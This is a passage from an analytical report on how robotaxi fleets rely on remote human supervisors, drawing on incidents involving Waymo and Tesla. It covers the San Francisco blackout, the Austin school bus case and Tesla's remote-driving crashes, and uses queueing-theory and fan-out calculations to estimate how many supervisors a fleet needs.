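The waiting cars then made things worse, because a car stopped at a junction holds up other traffic, including other Waymos, which may be stuck long enough to need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If one car can move only after another does, agents have to answer requests in the right order. A system that treats each request as independent might assign its scarce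 agents to cars that are still blocked.

Once Waymo knew that a whole district had lost power, most of the cars' requests for help had the same answer, and one person could have given it for every car.

### Waymo's fix and its critics

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars treat dark signals there as part of an outage and send fewer requests for remote help. A sudden rise in requests about broken signals also triggers an alert so that staff can react sooner. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing in March that when cars meet dark lights in a regional outage, "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also described a triage system for operational problems and more training for the people who answer its hotline.

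With the message, the agents' workload barely depends on the number of cars at dark signals, which extra staff could not achieve. But it works only if somebody knows the question in advance. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes a later incident in the same city. During holiday gridlock in July 2026, Waymos idled until their batteries ran out, and they blocked traffic for hours. A message to the fleet can't move a car with an empty battery, so someone has to go to each one.

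When a vehicle no longer asks a person what to do, it also loses that person's check on its decision. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis to improve how they handle closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Nothing links that recall to the blackout message, but it suggests that asking a person could still be worth the wait at a junction where police are directing traffic.

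Philip Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout were an "operational management failure", because the company could not cope with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He said they did not look like a software failure in the cars, and he thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but not right away. Reports to the city peaked after 5:55 pm, when Waymo had already stopped offering rides. Cars that stop taking passengers still have to reach a parking place or a depot, and that evening they could meet more dark signals on the way.

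Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report published in Insurance Journal. She and Koopman both favour extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. Backup staff would have shortened the queue of requests in December, but they would sit idle nearly every other day of the year, so companies have little reason to pay for them unless a regulator requires them.

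Before Waymo explained the backlog, Smith suggested that wireless links might have failed, the cars might have rejected all the advice that agents gave, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account of slow answers fits the last guess best, although it could equally describe a well-sorted queue with too few people to answer it. A large share of the cars eventually drove on, so a general communications failure is unlikely, though local failures remain possible.

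Smith also questioned whether the cars had shown Level 4 automation. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. That would mean the cars depended on people who were busy with the backlog.

In January, Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address. But in March, Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, said at the hearing that "absolutely we did not perform well" in communicating with first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it has for its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

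### A wrong answer in Austin

Agents in San Francisco answered too late, but an agent in Austin, Texas, answered while the car waited and gave the wrong answer. The Austin account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video, and the NTSB describes it as preliminary.

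At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. No crash occurred.

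The Waymo and five vehicles driven by people passed the bus. Until the agent answered, the Waymo had behaved better than any of those five drivers. Without a reply, it would presumably have stayed where it was, so a late answer would have been better than the wrong one.

Waymo's cars are supposed to check remote advice before following it, but in Austin the car followed bad advice. This seems to have happened because the remote agent supplied a fact that the software had requested and could not determine with confidence, whereas sensors can contradict a suggested route. Once the software accepted the answer, it had no remaining reason to stop, since the road ahead was clear of obstacles. Shi and colleagues had warned of a similar weakness in advice about drivable areas.

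A rider's video from Atlanta shows what may be the opposite error. His Waymo stopped sideways across a road during a three-point turn, apparently because of chains hanging from a height barrier. A representative tried to get it moving, then told him that the car was "not taking my suggestion". Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* could not verify the account, and nobody has established that the suggestion was good. If the rider's story is accurate, Waymo's cars do reject advice. This check would protect against a suggested path that conflicts with sensor data, though it would sometimes leave a car stuck, and it would give little protection against a wrong answer to a factual question.

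A company could put such questions to two agents and let the car go only if both say no, because a false "no" about a school bus could kill a child, while a false "yes" would delay the car by a minute. This would double the work for those requests but hardly change the total if such requests are rare.

As of September 2026, the NTSB had established the sequence of events but had not determined a probable cause. Nor had it explained why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see on screen or how long the agent took. The error is also of little use in settling the dispute over Waymo's overseas staff, since this agent worked in Michigan.

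The case is one of a series in which the role of remote staff is mostly unknown. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymos around school buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo reported finishing it. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

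The January case makes it harder to judge the update. The car recognised that something was wrong, stopped and asked for help, which may be what better software should do when it is unsure. It made its mistake after the handoff. A count of cars passing school buses would include this as a software failure, even though the software may have behaved correctly until it received the answer. Regulators would need the remote staff's replies in the other cases to tell whether the software had more often failed or behaved correctly up to that point.

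### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote staff can take direct control of a car, so their mistakes can cause a collision without any decision by the software. In *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, Lambert (2026) counted five such crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA. An earlier Electrek article, *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), covers the first three.

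| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed | Operator field in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | Not marked as remote |
| January 2026 | Austin | Temporary construction barricade | 9 mph | Not marked as remote |
| May 2026 | Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph | Remote |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | Remote |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph | Remote |

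The five crashes were minor because the cars were moving at less than 10 mph, which Tesla told Senator Markey was its limit for remote driving. The three in 2026 with the remote marking caused only property damage, and at least four of the five cars had no passengers. In the first two crashes, a Tesla safety monitor was aboard and had asked for help, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

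Tesla redacted the descriptions in its crash reports until May 2026. Without them, nobody outside Tesla could have known that the first two crashes involved a remote operator, because Tesla had not marked one in the standard field. Counting by that field alone still gives three crashes instead of five.

Tesla's crash data do not show how risky remote takeovers are. Lambert stresses that every takeover in the data ended in a collision, but a takeover that goes well never produces a crash report, and Tesla does not publish how often its staff take over. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical personal newsletter, reports that the company's cars drove nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor from late January to September 2026, and that three of the five crashes under remote driving happened in that period. That is about one such crash per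 650,000 miles. Staff would have crashed in about 0.15% of takeovers if they took over once every 1,000 miles, and in about 3% if they took over once every 20,000 miles. Both frequencies are hypothetical, and the published data fit either.

Motorhead also found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, because neither company lets its staff drive the cars remotely. The comparison therefore cannot show that their staff would drive better than Tesla's, but it does show that a company can run a robotaxi service without remote driving. The drawback is that Waymo has to send a person to some of the cars that Tesla's staff might free remotely.

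Electrek attributes the risk of remote driving to latency, a limited view and the lack of physical feel for the car. Latency could have contributed to the crash into the fence, because with a half-second delay a car moving at 8 mph travels about 1.8 metres before a correction takes effect. At 0.4 mph it travels only 9 centimetres. Even that might have mattered in Dallas, where the operator was steering out of a gap between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV, but a poor view of the car's corners seems at least as likely a cause. Tesla described the stump in Houston as hidden.

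In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before a person took over. A driver in the car might have scraped the SUV too. Even so, the crashes weaken the idea that handing a problem to a human resolves it, because remote operators get the problems the software could not solve and see them through a camera.

Tesla's own safety report includes collisions in which a remote operator was assisting or controlling the car, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*. In the report, Tesla claims 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October 2026 without an injury in a crash where the robotaxi made first contact. This is useful for judging harm to the public, but readers would also need the number of takeovers to judge the remote staff.

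### Police and fire crews as the fallback

More agents might have shortened the wait in San Francisco, but they would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin or the steering mistakes with the Teslas, because in those cases one person was dealing with one car. Pressure to answer quickly could reduce waits but lead to more wrong answers, although there is no evidence that the Austin agent was in a hurry.

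Many robotaxis have also stopped at once in Wuhan, in central China, so the problem is not limited to Waymo or to American cities. The cars in San Francisco were working and needed an answer from remote staff, but such answers may be useless if a fault in a company's own systems stops the fleet.

When remote help fails, the work often passes to whoever is nearest. When a robotaxi stops at an emergency scene in San Francisco, firefighters have to deal with it alongside their other work. They first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

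Before the blackout, on 8 June 2025, city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. In June 2026 a driver called the police after spending 50 minutes behind two stopped Waymos at a traffic light, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on a Bay Area freeway to clear debris. The officers held it back with their patrol cars, and the agency had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reported.

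Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. At the March hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that there was too much reliance on first responders to remove disabled cars. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. The training makes encounters safer and quicker, but it also prepares public employees to do recovery work that Waymo would otherwise have to staff.

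The subsidy on the night of the blackout was worth little money, since dispatchers spent less than three hours on the hotline calls. The timing was the bigger problem, because the power cut that filled Waymo's queue of requests also increased calls to the emergency services. Emergency operators handled 3,978 calls that day against an average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, some from people trapped in lifts, against a usual 507.

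## Queueing calculations of how many supervisors a fleet needs

Robotaxi companies have the same planning problem as emergency dispatchers. Requests arrive unpredictably, each one occupies a person for a while, and callers wait when everyone is busy. Call centres plan their staffing with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and several researchers have applied it to the remote supervision of vehicles. The formulas are well established, but the results depend on how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes to answer, and the companies that know those numbers do not publish them.

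### Offered load and the highest possible ratio

Take an invented fleet with 3,000 vehicles in service. Each vehicle sends one request an hour on average, and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to answer it. The fleet then sends 50 requests a minute, which take 25 minutes of work to answer, so the offered load is 25, meaning that 25 supervisors are busy on average. With V vehicles in service, r requests per vehicle per hour and a handling time of h hours, the load R is

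R = V × r × h

The number of supervisors on duty, N, has to be greater than R. Exactly 25 supervisors might seem enough for a load of 25, but requests arrive irregularly. In a quiet minute some supervisors sit idle, and they cannot store that time for the next busy minute. They never make it up, and the queue keeps growing. The condition N > R therefore puts a cap on the staffing ratio:

V / N < 1 / (r × h)

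In the example, the cap is 120 vehicles in service per supervisor. The cap does not depend on fleet size, so a company can raise it only if its vehicles send fewer requests or its staff answer them faster. If better software halved the request rate, the cap would double to 240. But software probably learns to handle the easy cases first, so the cases left for people may take longer. If the remaining requests took a minute each, the cap would fall back to 120.

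### How long vehicles wait

How far below the cap a company has to stay depends on how long its vehicles can wait. Call centres estimate waiting with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability C that a new request finds every supervisor busy:

C = X / (1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + X), where X = (Rᴺ/N!) × N/(N − R)

Each term of the sum stands for a number of requests in progress, from none up to N − 1, and its size is proportional to how often that number occurs. X stands for all the situations in which everyone is busy. The requests that do have to wait, wait h/(N − R) on average, so the wait depends on how many supervisors there are beyond the load. For the invented fleet of 3,000, the formula gives these results:

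| Supervisors on duty | Vehicles per supervisor | Requests that wait | Average wait of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 115 | 78% | 30 seconds |
| 28 | 107 | 46% | 10 seconds |
| 30 | 100 | 25% | 6 seconds |
| 35 | 86 | 4% | 3 seconds |

Increasing the number of supervisors from 26 to 30 cuts the average wait over all requests from 23 seconds to 1.5. Adding another five saves barely a second more. Response time also includes the 30 seconds the supervisor takes to read the scene and decide, so beyond about 30 people the company would do better to spend its money on a clearer screen than on more staff.

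A shortcut called the square-root staffing rule comes close to these results without the long sum:

N = R + z × √R

With unlimited staff, the number of people busy at any moment would average R and typically vary by about √R. The factor z sets how many multiples of √R the company staffs above the average. For a load of 25, the rule gives 30 supervisors with z = 1, and about a quarter of requests wait. With z = 2 it gives 35, and hardly any wait.

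Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, that staff answer them in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up or calls again. In their review of call-centre research, *Telephone Call Centers* (2003), Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum call the model an oversimplification for many uses. However, their data from 3,867 hours at a small call centre in 1999 show waits rising with workload much as the formula predicts. Vehicles break the last assumption. Waymo's cars often solve a problem before an answer arrives, which, like a caller hanging up, shortens the queue if staff have not yet opened the request. A car that has to ask again at the next junction lengthens the queue.

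The average rate also changes during the day, so call centres apply the formula to each half-hour separately and then fit people's shifts to the results. They add more staff to cover absences, training and meetings. A single ratio for a whole company averages over these changes and additions.

### Pooling helps less as the fleet grows

Large teams are more efficient than small ones because the quiet moments of some vehicles offset the busy moments of others. The next table uses the same request rate and handling time as the invented fleet and shows the smallest team for which at most a quarter of requests have to wait.

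| Vehicles in service | Offered load | Supervisors | Vehicles per supervisor | Share of time each supervisor is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 | 5 | 60 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 25 | 30 | 100 | 83% |
| 30,000 | 250 | 266 | 113 | 94% |

Ten cities with 300 vehicles each would need 50 supervisors in separate teams, but only 30 in a shared one. Ten fleets of 3,000 vehicles would need 300 supervisors in separate teams and 266 in a shared one. The saving drops from 40% to 11% because the larger fleets are already close to the cap of 120 vehicles per supervisor. A company with thousands of vehicles therefore cannot expect to have many more vehicles per supervisor as it grows.

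Splitting supervisors by certification loses some of the benefit of pooling. Suppose only specially certified staff may do a fifth of the work in the fleet of 3,000. That group has a load of 5 and needs 8 people, while the others have a load of 20 and need 25. The company needs 33 supervisors instead of 30. Gans and colleagues describe a large call centre whose agents were busy only about 80% of the time at the peak of the day. They believe this was because specialists could not take ordinary calls.

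A large pool is also more sensitive to forecast errors. Suppose it rains and every vehicle sends 10% more requests than planned. In the fleet of 300, the share of requests that wait rises only from 13% to 18%. In the fleet of 3,000, it rises from 25% to 54%, and the requests that wait do so for 12 seconds on average. In the fleet of 30,000, there is enough work to keep 275 people busy, but only 266 are on duty. The queue grows by more than 1,000 requests an hour, and after one hour a new request waits about two minutes.

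Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010), in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, study this problem for service systems in general. They treat the average arrival rate as uncertain, as it typically is when managers rely on forecasts, and compare the resulting staffing with the square-root rule, which covers random variation around a known average. For a load of 250, the rule adds 16 people, but a forecast that is 10% too low leaves the company 25 people short. To be safe against such an error, a company would need about 290 supervisors for 30,000 vehicles, or one for every 103 vehicles. A fleet a tenth of the size has almost as many vehicles per supervisor without that protection.

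### False alarms can outnumber real requests

The request rate depends on how often machines need help and on how the software decides that they need it. In an example with invented figures, software checks each of 1,000 robots once a minute. The robot needs help in one check out of 1,000. The software catches 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of checks on robots that are fine.

In an average minute, one of the 1,000 robots needs help, and the software reports it 95% of the time. The other 999 produce 20 false alarms. Supervisors therefore get about 21 requests a minute, about 95% of them false, even though the detector's error rates look low. At 30 seconds per request, the load is 10.5 and the square-root rule calls for 14 supervisors. The real cases alone would need two.

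If the robots needed help half as often, requests would fall only from 20.9 to 20.5 a minute. A stricter threshold would reduce requests much more. If it lowered false alarms to 0.5% and detection to 80%, supervisors would get about six requests a minute, and five people could handle them instead of 14. The software would, however, miss 12 robots an hour that need help, up from three. Most companies would accept that in a warehouse, where a missed robot stands idle in an aisle, but they probably should not on a public road, where the missed machine may be blocking an ambulance.

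The calculation assumes that a false alarm takes as long to handle as a real request, which is pessimistic. If supervisors could dismiss a false alarm in 10 seconds, the load would fall to 3.8 and six people would be enough, still three times as many as the real requests alone would need. This assumes that supervisors can tell a false alarm from a real request at a glance.

Waymo's vehicles have a low threshold for requesting help, which is reasonable if answers are quick and staff are plentiful. But any company can quickly change its staffing ratio by adjusting that threshold, without changing how well its vehicles drive.

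### Requests that arrive in batches

All of the calculations so far assume that vehicles request help independently of one another. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) drops that assumption. Its main example is look-ahead assistance. When a car approaches a situation its software can't interpret confidently, a computer simulates many ways the scene could develop and sends each version to a different person. The answers come back before the car gets there, and it uses the one for the version that matches what actually happens. One car therefore creates a batch of perhaps 100 tasks at once. Larger batches make the car safer because they cover more possible futures, and the company can also give the same scene to several people to catch mistakes.

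Their central result is that staffing grows in direct proportion to the size of the batches, but more slowly than the number of batches. Twice as many cars need less than twice as many people. Twice as many tasks per request need exactly twice as many. For batches of n tasks, their approximation replaces the spare staff in the square-root rule, z × √R, with

z × √(R × (n + 1)/2)

With n = 1 this is the ordinary rule. In the invented fleet, a load of 25 needs 30 supervisors if requests arrive singly. If the same work arrives in groups of ten, for example because ten robotaxis get stuck behind the same obstacle, the number of spare staff rises from 5 to almost 12 and the company needs 37 supervisors. Daw and colleagues point out that a planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people. They also warn that the approximation can fail when batches are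 rare, and they use an exact method for their own estimates.

Those estimates use both measured and assumed inputs. The measured inputs are miles driven, from taxi records and a national travel survey, and disengagement rates, from companies' 2018 reports to California. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated driving ends and a person takes over. Waymo reported one per 11,154 miles, and Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, reported one per 5,205. The calculations assume that each task takes one minute and use batches of 100, 250 and 500.

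For a fleet of 1,000 taxis, even disengagements in batches of 500 required no more operators than cars. On the same inputs, the fleet would have about 37 disengagements a day, which would keep an average of 13 people busy, but the company would have to keep hundreds on duty in case a batch arrived. Larger fleets would leave operators idle less often. If every car in the New York area were automated, batches of 100 would require about 2,700 operators at the busiest hour for 9.3 million cars (all cars owned, most of them parked), and the operators would be busy 87% of the time. Los Angeles has about twice the annual mileage of Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times the staff.

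*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) treats the problem as common to many kinds of service where requests arrive at the same moment or nearly so. That description fits the robotaxis of 2026 better than look-ahead assistance does. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes one request going to one agent, so its batches come from outside events that stop many cars at once.

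### A surge in which every car asks again

Daw and colleagues draw on earlier research to distinguish two ways requests can bunch together. An outside event can raise the request rate across the fleet, or each request can make further requests more likely. Both happened during the San Francisco blackout.

An invented example shows how the second effect works. A power cut darkens all the traffic signals in a district where 800 driverless vehicles are moving. Each vehicle drives for two minutes between junctions and stops at each one until a supervisor confirms that it may cross. There are 70 supervisors, and each answer takes one of them 30 seconds.

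The supervisors can give 140 answers a minute. Without queueing, each vehicle would take two and a half minutes per junction, and the fleet would send 320 requests a minute, more than twice what the supervisors can handle. The supervisors are therefore always busy, and the fleet crosses 140 junctions a minute. Each of the 800 vehicles crosses one junction every 5 minutes and 43 seconds on average. It spends 2 minutes of that time driving, 3 minutes and 13 seconds queueing, and 30 seconds getting its answer. At any moment about 280 vehicles are driving and 520 are standing at a junction.

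Erlang C cannot describe this situation, because requests bring more work than the staff can handle, and the formula then predicts a queue that grows without limit. In reality the queue stops growing at about 450 vehicles, since a waiting vehicle does not send new requests. The queue lasts as long as the signals stay dark, and a passenger whose route has ten junctions spends 57 minutes on a trip that normally takes 20. Any other request in the same queue, such as one about a car blocking a fire engine, also waits more than three minutes unless the company lets urgent requests go first.

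Doubling the staff to 140 would cut the queueing time to about 20 seconds per junction, and it would take about 160 people to remove it almost entirely. Halving the handling time to 15 seconds would cut it to about 35 seconds with the original 70 people. Neither change would help nearly as much as Waymo's later fix of telling the whole fleet about the outage. The example is too severe to be a reconstruction of the blackout, because its vehicles would make 7,000 crossings in 50 minutes, while Waymo reported about that many for the whole Saturday. The same mechanism would work at a lower intensity, but nobody outside Waymo can tell how intense it was during the blackout without the company's request numbers.

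### Goodall's estimate for all driving in the United States

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) reports Goodall's earlier calculation, made with the Erlang C formula, that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators if every vehicle drove itself. That is a small number for a country with about 12 million vehicles on the road at an average moment.

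Goodall used two measured inputs. According to the national travel survey, people drive 101 billion hours a year, and Waymo's test cars disengaged once per 397 hours in California in 2018. He assumed that vehicles would need remote help as often as those cars disengaged and that each case would take five minutes. These inputs alone give an average of about 2,400 operators busy at any time, an eighth of his total of 19,072. In his 2024 article, he says only that the operators would work in shifts. Shifts can explain much of the gap, because a person who works 2,000 hours a year covers less than a quarter of the hours in a post staffed day and night, so 2,400 posts need more than 10,000 people. Rush hours presumably explain most of the rest.

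The request rate is the weak point of this estimate. If vehicles needed help once an hour instead of once every 397 hours, the same method would give about 7.6 million operators, more people than could plausibly do the job. Disengagements in a test programme are also a poor substitute for requests, because the human driver in those cars could deal with minor problems on the spot, whereas a driverless car has to ask a remote operator for help.

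Goodall uses the figure to show what happens when requests are not independent at all. He considers a government that wants to stop all traffic in a city. It could jam the vehicles' wireless links, mark roads as closed on the digital maps, or put out traffic cones that the software will not drive past. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at an average moment. If they all requested a remote driver at once, they would outnumber the entire country's 19,072 operators by nearly eight to one. Even if every operator were on duty, served only Boston and finished with each car in five minutes, the last cars would wait more than half an hour. Driving a car home would take longer than five minutes, and if the government had jammed the links, no operator could reach the cars at all.

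### Requests that cannot wait

A car about to join a motorway at speed cannot wait for a supervisor's answer, as a car unsure about a parked van can. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) models supervisors who take control of automated vehicles during dangerous merges. A merge counts as dangerous if the merging vehicle and a vehicle already on the motorway could both reach the merge point within a few seconds when accelerating as hard as possible. If all the supervisors are busy, the vehicle merges without one.

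The share of vehicles that go unsupervised follows from a related formula, known as Erlang B, which has no queue:

B = (Rᴺ/N!) / (1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rᴺ/N!)

At the invented fleet's load of 25, a team of 30 supervisors would leave 5% of requests unanswered. Missing only one in a thousand would take 41 supervisors, and missing one in a million would take 52, which would lower the ratio from 100 vehicles per supervisor to 58. Pooling supervisors matters more here than in ordinary queues. To miss one request in a million, three separate teams with a load of 8 each would need 75 people in total, while a combined team would need 51. If missing one in ten were acceptable, the separate teams would need 33 people and the combined team 27.

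The paper mainly proposes preventing requests rather than adding supervisors to handle them. It compares three kinds of automated vehicle. An unconnected vehicle shares no information, so a merging vehicle has to allow for every place it could be. A connected vehicle announces its path, so the merging vehicle only has to avoid the place it will be. A cooperative vehicle also changes its driving to make room, for example by slowing down before the merge point and holding back the traffic behind it. When 30% of vehicles were automated, the same team of supervisors covered 99.9999% of dangerous merges with cooperation and just over 90% without it.

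Nearly all the inputs to that result are assumptions, including that vehicles arrive at random, that supervisors spend 15 to 60 seconds on each merge, and that the motorway is a single-lane ring. Three years later the group replaced some of these assumptions with data. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) simulated traffic at 1,097 merge points, using counts measured in three California counties on one Wednesday in August 2018.

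| Los Angeles County, share of vehicles automated | Peak supervisors, unconnected vehicles | Peak supervisors, cooperative vehicles | Average supervisors, cooperative vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 25 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 48 | 36 | 11.3 |
| 75% | 67 | 38 | 12.0 |

Cooperation helped in the simulation too, and it helped more as more vehicles were automated. The ring model had predicted that the total number of supervisors would fall overall as cooperative vehicles spread, but in Los Angeles the total rose from 25 to 38, and only the number per vehicle fell. In San Bernardino County, where traffic is thinner, vehicles that only announced their paths needed fewer supervisors at the 50% level than cooperative ones, 27 compared with 33. Cooperation reduced speed by at most about 3%.

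The gap between peak and average is large everywhere. A team big enough for the peak in Los Angeles would be busy less than a third of the day on average. Pooling supervisors across the three counties reduced the number needed, and the reduction was larger when the required reliability was higher, as the formula predicts.

The simulation uses real traffic counts, but the merges and supervisors are simulated. It counts a supervisor as busy only while a collision is possible, and it leaves out the time people need between tasks. The paper allows five seconds for taking over and cites a review in which most studies reported shorter averages. That research largely concerns drivers taking back control of the car they are sitting in, and a remote supervisor connecting to an unfamiliar car would probably need longer. The 2021 study had allowed five to eight seconds. More importantly, the supervisors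 in both studies drive the vehicles at motorway speed, which none of the companies that answered Senator Markey allows. The staffing numbers therefore do not apply to today's fleets. The principle of designing vehicles so that they do not need to request help still applies, and Waymo followed it when it enabled its cars to recognise a regional power cut.

### From 15 vehicles per supervisor to 4,764

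Hickert and colleagues' 2024 paper also cites one of the few request rates to become public. According to a 2023 New York Times report, Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. Five years earlier, Cruise had reported one disengagement per 5,205 miles in the same city. The intervention rate was at least a thousand times the earlier disengagement rate, and most of the gap almost certainly exists because the two rates measure different events. Anyone who plans remote staffing from disengagement rates may therefore underestimate the number of requests by a factor of a thousand.

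The cap formula shows how that changes the staffing ratio. The table assumes an average speed of 20 mph where a source gives miles instead of hours.

| Source of the request rate | Time between one vehicle's requests | Work per request | Most vehicles one supervisor could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall: Waymo's 2018 disengagements (measured) | 397 hours | 5 minutes (assumed) | 4,764 |
| Daw and colleagues: Cruise's 2018 disengagements (measured) | 260 hours | 100 tasks of 1 minute (assumed) | 156 |
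| Invented fleet | 1 hour | 30 seconds | 120 |
| Hickert and colleagues, 2021: one merge per motorway trip (assumed) | 18 minutes | 1 minute (assumed) | 18 |
| Cruise in San Francisco (press report) | 7.5 to 15 minutes | 30 seconds (assumed here) | 15 to 30 |

These caps leave no room for waiting, so real ratios would have to be lower. Cruise also aimed for very quick answers, and the 2024 paper cites a figure that Cruise staff answered 98% of remote sessions within three seconds. A company with a load of 25 and sessions that last 30 seconds would need 35 people rather than 30 to match that.

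Waymo's disclosed headcount is not enough to place the company within this range. Suppose about 1,190 of its cars were on the road at an average moment in February, which is the earlier estimate at 20 mph, and that an answer takes 30 seconds. Seventy agents could then handle a load of about 62 with short waits, which is about six requests per car per hour. The load could equally be 7, or less than one request per car per hour, with most agents idle because the company wants quick answers or is preparing to grow. A 15% rise in requests would overwhelm the staff in the first case, while in the second the same 70 people could serve nearly nine times as many cars.

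## Studies of people supervising several machines at once

The staffing calculations assumed that every supervisor takes a fixed time per request, such as 30 seconds, however busy or tired they are. But people slow down when too many machines need them at once, and they may also react slowly after a long quiet spell. Researchers have studied both effects, mainly with simulated drones and ground robots and more recently with simulated driverless cars.

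### Three ways to calculate fan-out

The idea of fan-out started from how robots perform when their users neglect them. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its user chooses until it reaches a tree or a rock, where it stops and waits. The longer the user ignores it, the more likely it is to be standing still. Neglect time is how long a robot stays above some minimum level of performance without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level.

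If a delivery robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person could in principle serve ten such robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) developed this approach in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to find out how much time a robot's autonomy and interface leave a person for other tasks or robots.

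In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used activity time, the time a robot spends working, instead of neglect time. The two measures give slightly different results if the robot stands still while it gets help. In the example, the person serves ten robots, but only nine are moving at any moment.

Both calculations assume that help starts the instant a robot needs it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a study of drones, adds the time a vehicle spends waiting because the person is helping another vehicle or has not noticed that it needs help. For example, a delivery robot might wait half a minute for the first reason and a minute for the second.

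| Version | Formula | Example, in minutes | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and Wood | Activity time / interaction time | 9 / 1 | 9 |
| Crandall and colleagues | Neglect time / interaction time + 1 | 9 / 1 + 1 | 10 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 | 9 / (1 + 1.5) + 1 | 4.6 |

The waiting time in the last formula depends on how many robots the person supervises. Suppose ten robots request help at irregular moments and the answers vary in length but average one minute. In a standard queueing model, the person is busy 83% of the time, each robot waits an average of two minutes, and only seven or eight of the ten are moving at a typical moment. With five robots, the wait falls to about half a minute, as in the example.

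The last formula also counts a robot's waiting time as time the person is busy, although the person may be helping another robot meanwhile. It therefore tends to underestimate how many robots one person could serve. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a limit rather than a forecast.

If no vehicle has to wait for help, fan-out equals the staffing cap from the queueing calculations. A vehicle in the hypothetical fleet drives for 59.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, so both are 120. A high fan-out can therefore mislead in the same way as a high staffing ratio. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can raise neglect time by slowing the robot down, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robotaxi company could do something similar by keeping its cars off difficult streets, which would raise the ratio but make passengers' trips longer.

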